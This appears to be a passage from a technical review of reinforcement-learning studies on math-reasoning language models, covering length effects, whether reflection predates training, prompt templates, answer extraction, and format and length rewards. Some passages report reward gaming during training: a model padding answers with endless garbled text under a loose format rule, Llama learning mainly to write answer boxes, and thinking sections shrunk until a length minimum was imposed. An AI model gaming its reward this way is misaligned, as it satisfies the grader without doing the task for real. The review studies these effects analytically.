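The best length depends on the model and the problems. On AIME 2025, the hardest of the four mathematics benchmarks, accuracy for Qwen3-4B-Base kept rising with length, from 13.3% to 21.5%. For Qwen3-1.7B, the version without a penalty did about as well as the best penalized one, or slightly better. The penalties also change what a model learns, so these comparisons don't show that cutting a particular response short would improve it.

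Nohara and colleagues then looked at each model's most common answer to each problem. This answer was correct on more problems as length increased, even where average accuracy had stopped rising. Suppose a model with short responses always solves 5 of 10 problems and never solves the others, while a model with longer responses solves each of 7 problems in 60% of attempts and never solves the other 3. The second model's most common answer could be correct on 7 problems instead of 5, but its average accuracy would be 42% instead of 50%.

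The extra tokens lead these models to the right answer on more problems, but they also make individual attempts less consistent. The added length can therefore help someone who samples many responses and takes the most common answer, even when it doesn't help someone who samples only one.

### Reflection before training

Even useful reflection isn't evidence that reinforcement learning produced it if the base model already reflected. *DeepSeek-R1* presents reflection as something R1-Zero developed during reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues tested R1-Zero's base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, on MATH questions with DeepSeek's template and found a fair amount of self-reflection. In one response about Pascal's triangle, the base model wrote that it was overthinking, started again and gave a correct formula for the number of entries in the first $n$ rows.

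A question counted as showing reflection if at least one of eight responses contained it. This is a good test of whether reflection was available for the reward to reinforce, but it doesn't measure how common reflection was. Reflection was more frequent in R1-Zero's responses than in its base model's, so training did increase it. The result does rule out the claim that reinforcement learning introduced the behaviour.

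*Inherited, Not Invented* (2026), which tracks the word "wait" through one base model's pretraining and later training, cites several studies that found self-correction before any reinforcement learning. It notes that Tang and colleagues reported that self-verification emerged in their trillion-parameter model, but didn't give the base model's rate. Without that baseline, we can't tell whether the behaviour was new or just became more frequent. DAPO's example of a model that began to write "wait a moment" is weak for a different reason, because *Inherited, Not Invented* found that such phrases were isolated cases at the rates it measured.

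Mistral-Small-24B has a known, low baseline, which makes it better evidence of emergence than any of the Qwen runs. But a rate near zero may still be enough to learn from. *SimpleRL-Zoo* sampled 8,192 responses per batch, eight for each of 1,024 questions. A behaviour that occurs in one response in a thousand would appear about eight times per batch, and the reward could reinforce it whenever it led to a right answer. The Mistral result shows that a correctness reward can make a rare behaviour common, which is a large change in how the model reasons, but it doesn't show that the reward created the behaviour.

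## Where a stable output format comes from

As with reflection, training can make an output format common without having created it. The base model may have learned the format in pretraining, or the template may describe it. The answer extraction rule may accept only answers written in that format, and a format reward may reinforce it directly. Most runs combine several of these influences, so a run without a format reward can still push the model toward a format.

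### Pretraining and the template

Qwen2.5 base models answer questions even without a template, whereas DeepSeek-V3-Base was the least likely to do so of the models Liu and colleagues tested. They also measured how much the prompt affects accuracy in two Qwen2.5-Math models before reinforcement learning. They tried DeepSeek's template and the Qwen-Math template, which uses chat markers and asks for step-by-step reasoning with the final answer in a LaTeX box. The table gives average accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks.

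| Prompt | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B (%) | Qwen2.5-Math-7B (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Question alone | 33.1 | 38.2 |
| Qwen-Math template | 24.2 | 26.5 |
| Four worked examples, then the question | 19.7 | 23.8 |
| DeepSeek's template | 7.9 | 0.0 |

DeepSeek's template lowered the 7B model's score from 38.2% to zero. Liu and colleagues say the template destroys an ability that reinforcement learning later rebuilds. The score alone doesn't show whether the model stopped reasoning well or only stopped giving answers the grader could read, but either way it had not lost any mathematical knowledge.

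They then trained the 1.5B model with each template and with no template, using Dr. GRPO. With a suitable set of questions, all three versions reached about 40%. The gain was about 7 points without a template and about 32 points with DeepSeek's template, but about 25 of those 32 points only made up for the drop the template had caused. A large gain in a zero RL run may therefore come more from overcoming a badly matched template than from new reasoning ability.

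The template also changed which training questions worked. With DeepSeek's template, narrow question sets led to a lower plateau. With the Qwen-Math template, training on GSM8K nearly doubled accuracy and gave the best final result, although its problems are much easier than the test problems. Liu and colleagues conclude that when the template suits the model, training only needs to reinforce its existing behavior, while a mismatched model has more to learn from the questions.

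*SimpleRL-Zoo* adapted the prompt template to the model. Qwen2.5 models from 7B up got a prompt with chat markers that asked for a boxed answer. Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and the two smallest Qwen2.5 models got a plain question-and-answer layout ending in "Let's think step by step". In preliminary experiments, the more complex prompt had made weak models produce a lot of irrelevant or nonsensical text early on, which destabilized training. A base model whose training data contained few chat markers is poor at predicting what should follow them, but ordinary web pages and textbooks provide many examples of questions followed by answers.

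### Answer extraction as an implicit format reward

Open-Reasoner-Zero has no format reward, but its correctness reward also selects for format because the grader gives 0 to a right answer outside the answer tags. Hu and colleagues, however, present the model's stable format as a product of the correctness reward alone.

Suppose 60% of a model's responses to a question use the tags, and half of those are correct. Tagged responses earn an average reward of 0.5, while untagged ones earn 0 however good their reasoning is. The average reward across all responses is 0.3, so each correct tagged response has an advantage of +0.7 and every other response has −0.3. The average advantage of tagged responses is +0.2, so the update makes the tags more common.

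The covariance formula for length works just as well for tags. If $f$ is the share of responses that use them, and $r_{\text{tag}}$ and $r_{\text{none}}$ are the average rewards with and without them, the idealized learner changes that share by

$$\Delta f\approx\eta\,f(1-f)\,(r_{\text{tag}}-r_{\text{none}}).$$

In the example, a step with $\eta=0.1$ raises the share of tagged responses from 60% to 61.2%. If the grader accepted answers anywhere in the response, and untagged responses were also right half the time, tagged and untagged responses would earn the same average reward and the share would stay at 60%.

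The pressure to use the tags also depends on accuracy. It is 25 times weaker when 2% of the tagged responses are correct than when 50% are. With an extraction rule, a model that can already solve many of the problems therefore learns the format quickly, while a model that can't hardly learns it at all.

Hu and colleagues were surprised that, with their template, even the untrained model was likely to produce a well-formatted response. The share of responses that followed the format rose rapidly early in training. The researchers conclude that format is easy to learn and needs no elaborate reward.

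Their template gives the model a lot of help, however. It describes the think and answer tags, shows them in a schematic example, and requires the answer to be inside answer tags. It also ends with an opening think tag, so the model never has to write that tag itself. The grader doesn't check the closing think tag, but training can reinforce it anyway because it tends to appear in the same responses as the answer tags.

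The format in Open-Reasoner-Zero thus has at least three plausible sources: Qwen's pretraining, the template and the extraction rule. Hu and colleagues' curve shows that a model can settle into a format without a separate reward for it, but not how much each source contributed, because they didn't compare their grader with one that accepts answers anywhere in the response.

*InftyThink+* (2026) argues for implicit enforcement of the format. It trains a model to reason in rounds. After each round, a program splits the output into reasoning and a summary, and uses the summary to build the next prompt. Malformed output breaks this loop, so the model can't finish the task and earns little or no reward. The researchers therefore consider a format reward largely redundant, and worry that it would encourage superficial template matching.

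Extraction rules also affect how large the gains from training appear. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) compared a base model with ProRL, a model already trained with reinforcement learning, on the puzzles in Reasoning Gym. The base model's answers often didn't match the format the verifier required, while those of ProRL, which had trained on Reasoning Gym data, generally did. Under the original extraction rule, some of ProRL's lead would therefore have come from formatting. To make the comparison fairer, the researchers clarified the instructions and widened the rule. The new rule checks for answer tags first, also accepts boxed answers, and as a last resort takes whatever follows the closing think tag.

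### Explicit format rewards

*SimpleRL-Zoo* tested a reward that enforces a format directly. The comparison run kept the usual 1/0 reward but gave −1 to any response that broke the required format, for example by leaving out the box.

Llama-3.1-8B's responses grew rapidly early in training without becoming more accurate, and the model eventually collapsed. Qwen2.5-7B followed the format from the start, but later its accuracy fell and its reasoning became much shorter. The researchers say that strict format rules penalize many correct attempts by models that can't yet follow the rules. They recommend keeping answers checkable while leaving the model room to explore.

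An explicit format term in the reward can do more damage than a strict extraction rule. For example, suppose a weak model boxes 20% of its answers and is right 10% of the time, whether or not it uses a box. The table shows the advantage of each kind of response (its reward minus the average reward) under four reward rules. In the last three, the grader reads only boxed answers.

| Response | Share (%) | Answer accepted anywhere | Boxed answers only | −1 for no box | 0.9 for a right answer, 0.1 for a box |
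|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Right, boxed | 2 | +0.90 | +0.98 | +1.78 | +0.96 |
| Wrong, boxed | 18 | −0.10 | −0.02 | +0.78 | +0.06 |
| Right, no box | 8 | +0.90 | −0.02 | −0.22 | −0.04 |
| Wrong, no box | 72 | −0.10 | −0.02 | −0.22 | −0.04 |

A strict extraction rule gives no reward for correct answers without a box, but it never reinforces a wrong answer. With the −1 penalty, wrong boxed answers have a large positive advantage. Because they are nine times as common as correct boxed answers, they receive about 80% of the positive weight, and the model learns mainly to write boxes. The researchers likewise describe Llama as learning mainly the format and failing to learn how to answer correctly.

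The problem fades as the model learns the format. If $a$ is the accuracy of boxed answers, wrong boxed answers have a positive advantage only while the share of boxed responses is below $1/(1+a)$, or 91% in this example. The problem doesn't arise for a strong model that already boxes nearly everything.

That may also explain why Tang and colleagues could train Ring-Zero with much the same reward. They gave 2 to a right answer in the required format, 1 to a wrong answer in that format and 0 to anything else. Each value is exactly one point higher than in the *SimpleRL-Zoo* penalty run, and subtracting the group average removes the difference, so the two rewards produce identical advantages. Yet one run collapsed and the other succeeded. The effect of a format reward must therefore depend on the model and on how hard the format is for it, though the two projects also differ in almost everything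 else.

The late decline of Qwen2.5-7B needs another explanation, since the model was already following the format. Truncation may be the cause. A response that reaches the token limit before its final answer has no box, so the penalty lowers its score from 0 to −1 and adds pressure to write shorter responses. This would fit the shorter reasoning, but nobody has tested it. *SimpleRL-Zoo* also says that rigid format rewards often cause overthinking, which fits Llama's longer responses but not Qwen's shorter ones.

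Many later projects still include a format reward, often with a small weight. *Grounding Multimodal Reasoning with Evidence-Ablated Negatives* (2026), which trains models on images and text, weights accuracy at 0.9 and format at 0.1 so that correctness dominates but the model still has a small incentive to write readable answers. The small format weight greatly reduces the advantage of a wrong boxed answer, as the last column of the table shows.

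GRPO can undo that protection on hard questions. If every answer in a group is wrong, only the format term varies, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels its weight, just as it does with a small length bonus. If two of eight wrong answers are boxed, those two get an advantage of +1.73 whether the format term is worth 0.1 or 1. With the weak model in the example, about 85% of groups of eight would contain no correct boxed answer.

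A format reward can also encourage shortcuts. *Language as a Latent Variable for Reasoning Optimization* (2026) gives one point for a right answer and one for a response with a marked thinking section and an answer in the required form. The format point also requires at least 100 characters in the thinking section, a rule the researchers added to stop the model from writing almost nothing there. A rise in length from a few words to 100 characters in such a run would therefore not be spontaneous.

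### Requiring the response to stop

The best evidence for strict format rules comes from Tang and colleagues, who compared a loose rule with a stricter one on their 104B model. The loose rule required only a thinking section in think tags and allowed anything after it. Under this rule, the model added garbled text after its answers and never stopped.

Under the strict rule, a response could earn credit only if it put the answer in its own tags and ended immediately after the closing tag. This stopped the runaway growth in response length, and Tang and colleagues used the rule in every stage of training.

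They say that the model exploited the loose rule, but the rule neither rewarded nor penalized trailing text. A right answer followed by thousands of meaningless tokens scored the same as a right answer alone, so the covariance between length and reward can't explain why the text kept growing.

This comparison shows that the details of the format rule matter. It doesn't show that a correctness reward needs a format reward, because both runs had one. A grader that rewards only correctness could have the same effect by giving 0 to any response that continues after its answer. The study of optimization methods partly does this by checking only the last 300 characters. A program can also stop generation at the closing answer tag, so there is no trailing text to reward or punish.

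Hu and colleagues' rule has the same gap in principle, since it bases the reward on the text between the answer tags and ignores what follows. They report no runaway text, perhaps because their models usually stopped on their own.

### Step headings that no reward required

Inside the thinking section, Tang and colleagues' trillion-parameter model began to divide its reasoning into numbered steps with titles. In one response about a probability distribution, it examines the problem, simplifies the formula, and uses two later steps to check the result. Other responses have numbered headings without the word "step". The model was rewarded for the tags throughout training but never for these headings, so the headings are better evidence of spontaneous structure than the tags are.

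The prompt did ask the model to "reason step by step", and a model that has read many textbooks and worked solutions could easily respond with numbered steps. Tang and colleagues don't report how often the base model wrote such headings. They suggest that the headings reflect a kind of forward planning, in which the model sets a goal for the next stretch of text before writing it. The examples are compatible with this, but they would look the same if the model had only copied the style of its training data.

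The grader may also have contributed. For the harder problems in later stages, Tang and colleagues replaced the fixed matching rule with a language model that compared the response with the reference answer. If this judge was more likely to accept well-organized responses, the correctness reward would have unintentionally favored headings. This is speculative, and the headings may have appeared before the judge was in use.

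Tang and colleagues also asked a language model to compare their model's reasoning with that of four other strong models on 90 AIME problems. The judge rated their model's reasoning clearer in most cases. This supports their claim about readability, but the headings alone may explain the ratings, and they did not repeat the comparison with the headings removed.

A second experiment tested whether other models could learn from the reasoning. After fine-tuning on 100,000 of the trillion-parameter model's responses, Qwen2.5-32B scored 78.4%, compared with 72.6% for the version that DeepSeek trained on 800,000 responses from DeepSeek-R1. Tang and colleagues attribute the higher score to the step structure. But their model is also considerably better at mathematics than DeepSeek-R1, so Qwen2.5-32B may have learned more from its solutions regardless of their layout.

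### Training on format alone

If much of the early gain in zero RL comes from learning a readable format, a reward for format alone should produce much of that gain. Xin, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length*, using Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the Qwen-Math template. Their format reward was 1 if the response had a box containing valid mathematics, even if the answer was wrong. It was 0 otherwise, such as when the box was empty or a bracket was unclosed.

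For about the first 15 steps, accuracy rose as fast with the format-only reward, which never checked answers, as with a correctness reward. Those steps accounted for more than 85% of the total improvement. The format-only run then stalled, while the correctness run kept improving slowly. Over three benchmarks, the untrained model averaged 36.6%, the format-only model 51.6% and the correctness model 53.0%, so the format-only reward produced about nine-tenths of the gain that the correctness reward did.

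A second measurement helps separate format from reasoning. Xin and colleagues sampled 64 responses to each problem in MATH500 and recorded how many had a valid format and how many were correct. The last column of the table divides the number of correct responses by the number with a valid format. If the grader counts only validly formatted responses as correct, this ratio is the accuracy of those responses.

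| Training | Valid format (%) | Right (%) | Right among valid (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 87.3 | 61.7 | 70.7 |
| Correctness reward | 95.0 | 74.0 | 77.9 |
| Format reward only | 96.3 | 70.1 | 72.8 |
| Fine-tuning on its own well-formatted responses | 95.0 | 71.3 | 75.1 |
| Fine-tuning on reference solutions | 88.7 | 51.3 | 57.8 |

The correctness reward raised the share of validly formatted responses almost as much as the format reward did, without rewarding format separately. It also raised accuracy among well-formatted responses by about 7 points, compared with 2 points for the format reward, so it improved the answers themselves and not just their layout. Imitating reference solutions barely improved the format and made the model much less accurate.

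The format reward worked partly by repairing damage from the template. On MATH500, choosing the most likely token each time, the untrained model scored 50.8% with the Qwen-Math template, and format-only training raised this to 72.6%. Liu and colleagues got 69.0% from the same untrained model, also with a limit of 3,000 tokens, just by removing the template, so most of the apparent gain was available without training.

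The result probably doesn't extend to weaker models. Xin and colleagues warn that their method needs a base model that is already strong at the task, and they tested only one base model. A reward for boxes alone seems unlikely to do much for Llama-3.1-8B, which *SimpleRL-Zoo* measured at 13.6% on MATH500 before training.

Learning the format also made responses shorter. Average length fell over the first 30 steps under every reward tested, and it kept falling under the correctness reward and the format-only reward. At the start, the model often repeated itself, sometimes writing one box after another, but this largely disappeared within 15 steps. Early in a zero RL run, the format can therefore become more stable while responses get shorter, and any growth in length may begin only later.

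To get past the plateau, Xin and colleagues added a length reward. With $x$ as the response length divided by the maximum and $p=0.5$, it is

$$R_{\text{length}}=\begin{cases}1-\left(1-\dfrac{x}{p}\right)^2, & 0\le x\le p\\[8pt] 1-2\left(\dfrac{x-p}{1-p}\right)^2, & p<x\le 1.\end{cases}$$

The reward rises from 0 for an empty response to 1 at half the maximum length, then falls to −1 at the limit. A response with an invalid format can't earn a positive total. With this reward, length fell at first and then rose by 14% between steps 30 and 100, as the formula would encourage. With a different reward that kept rising with length, added to a correctness reward, 52.9% of responses were hitting the limit by step 54.

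The model trained with the combined format and length reward, which doesn't use the correct answers, averaged 56.8%, compared with 53.0% for the model trained with the correctness reward. More than half of that lead comes from two additional problems on AIME 2024. When Xin and colleagues trained on MATH instead, the combined-reward model led by 3.6 points only because it solved four more AIME problems. It tied on MATH500 and did worse on AMC 2023. Liu and colleagues trained the same base model with a correctness reward and Dr. GRPO, and their model scored 60.0% in Xin and colleagues' evaluation, higher than the combined-reward model.

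*Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) used a format-only reward as a control for a reward based on the model's confidence in its output. Neither reward requires known correct answers. The confidence reward generally gave higher accuracy. The researchers note that the two should give equal accuracy on a very easy benchmark, where a model that formats its answers correctly already gets nearly everything right.
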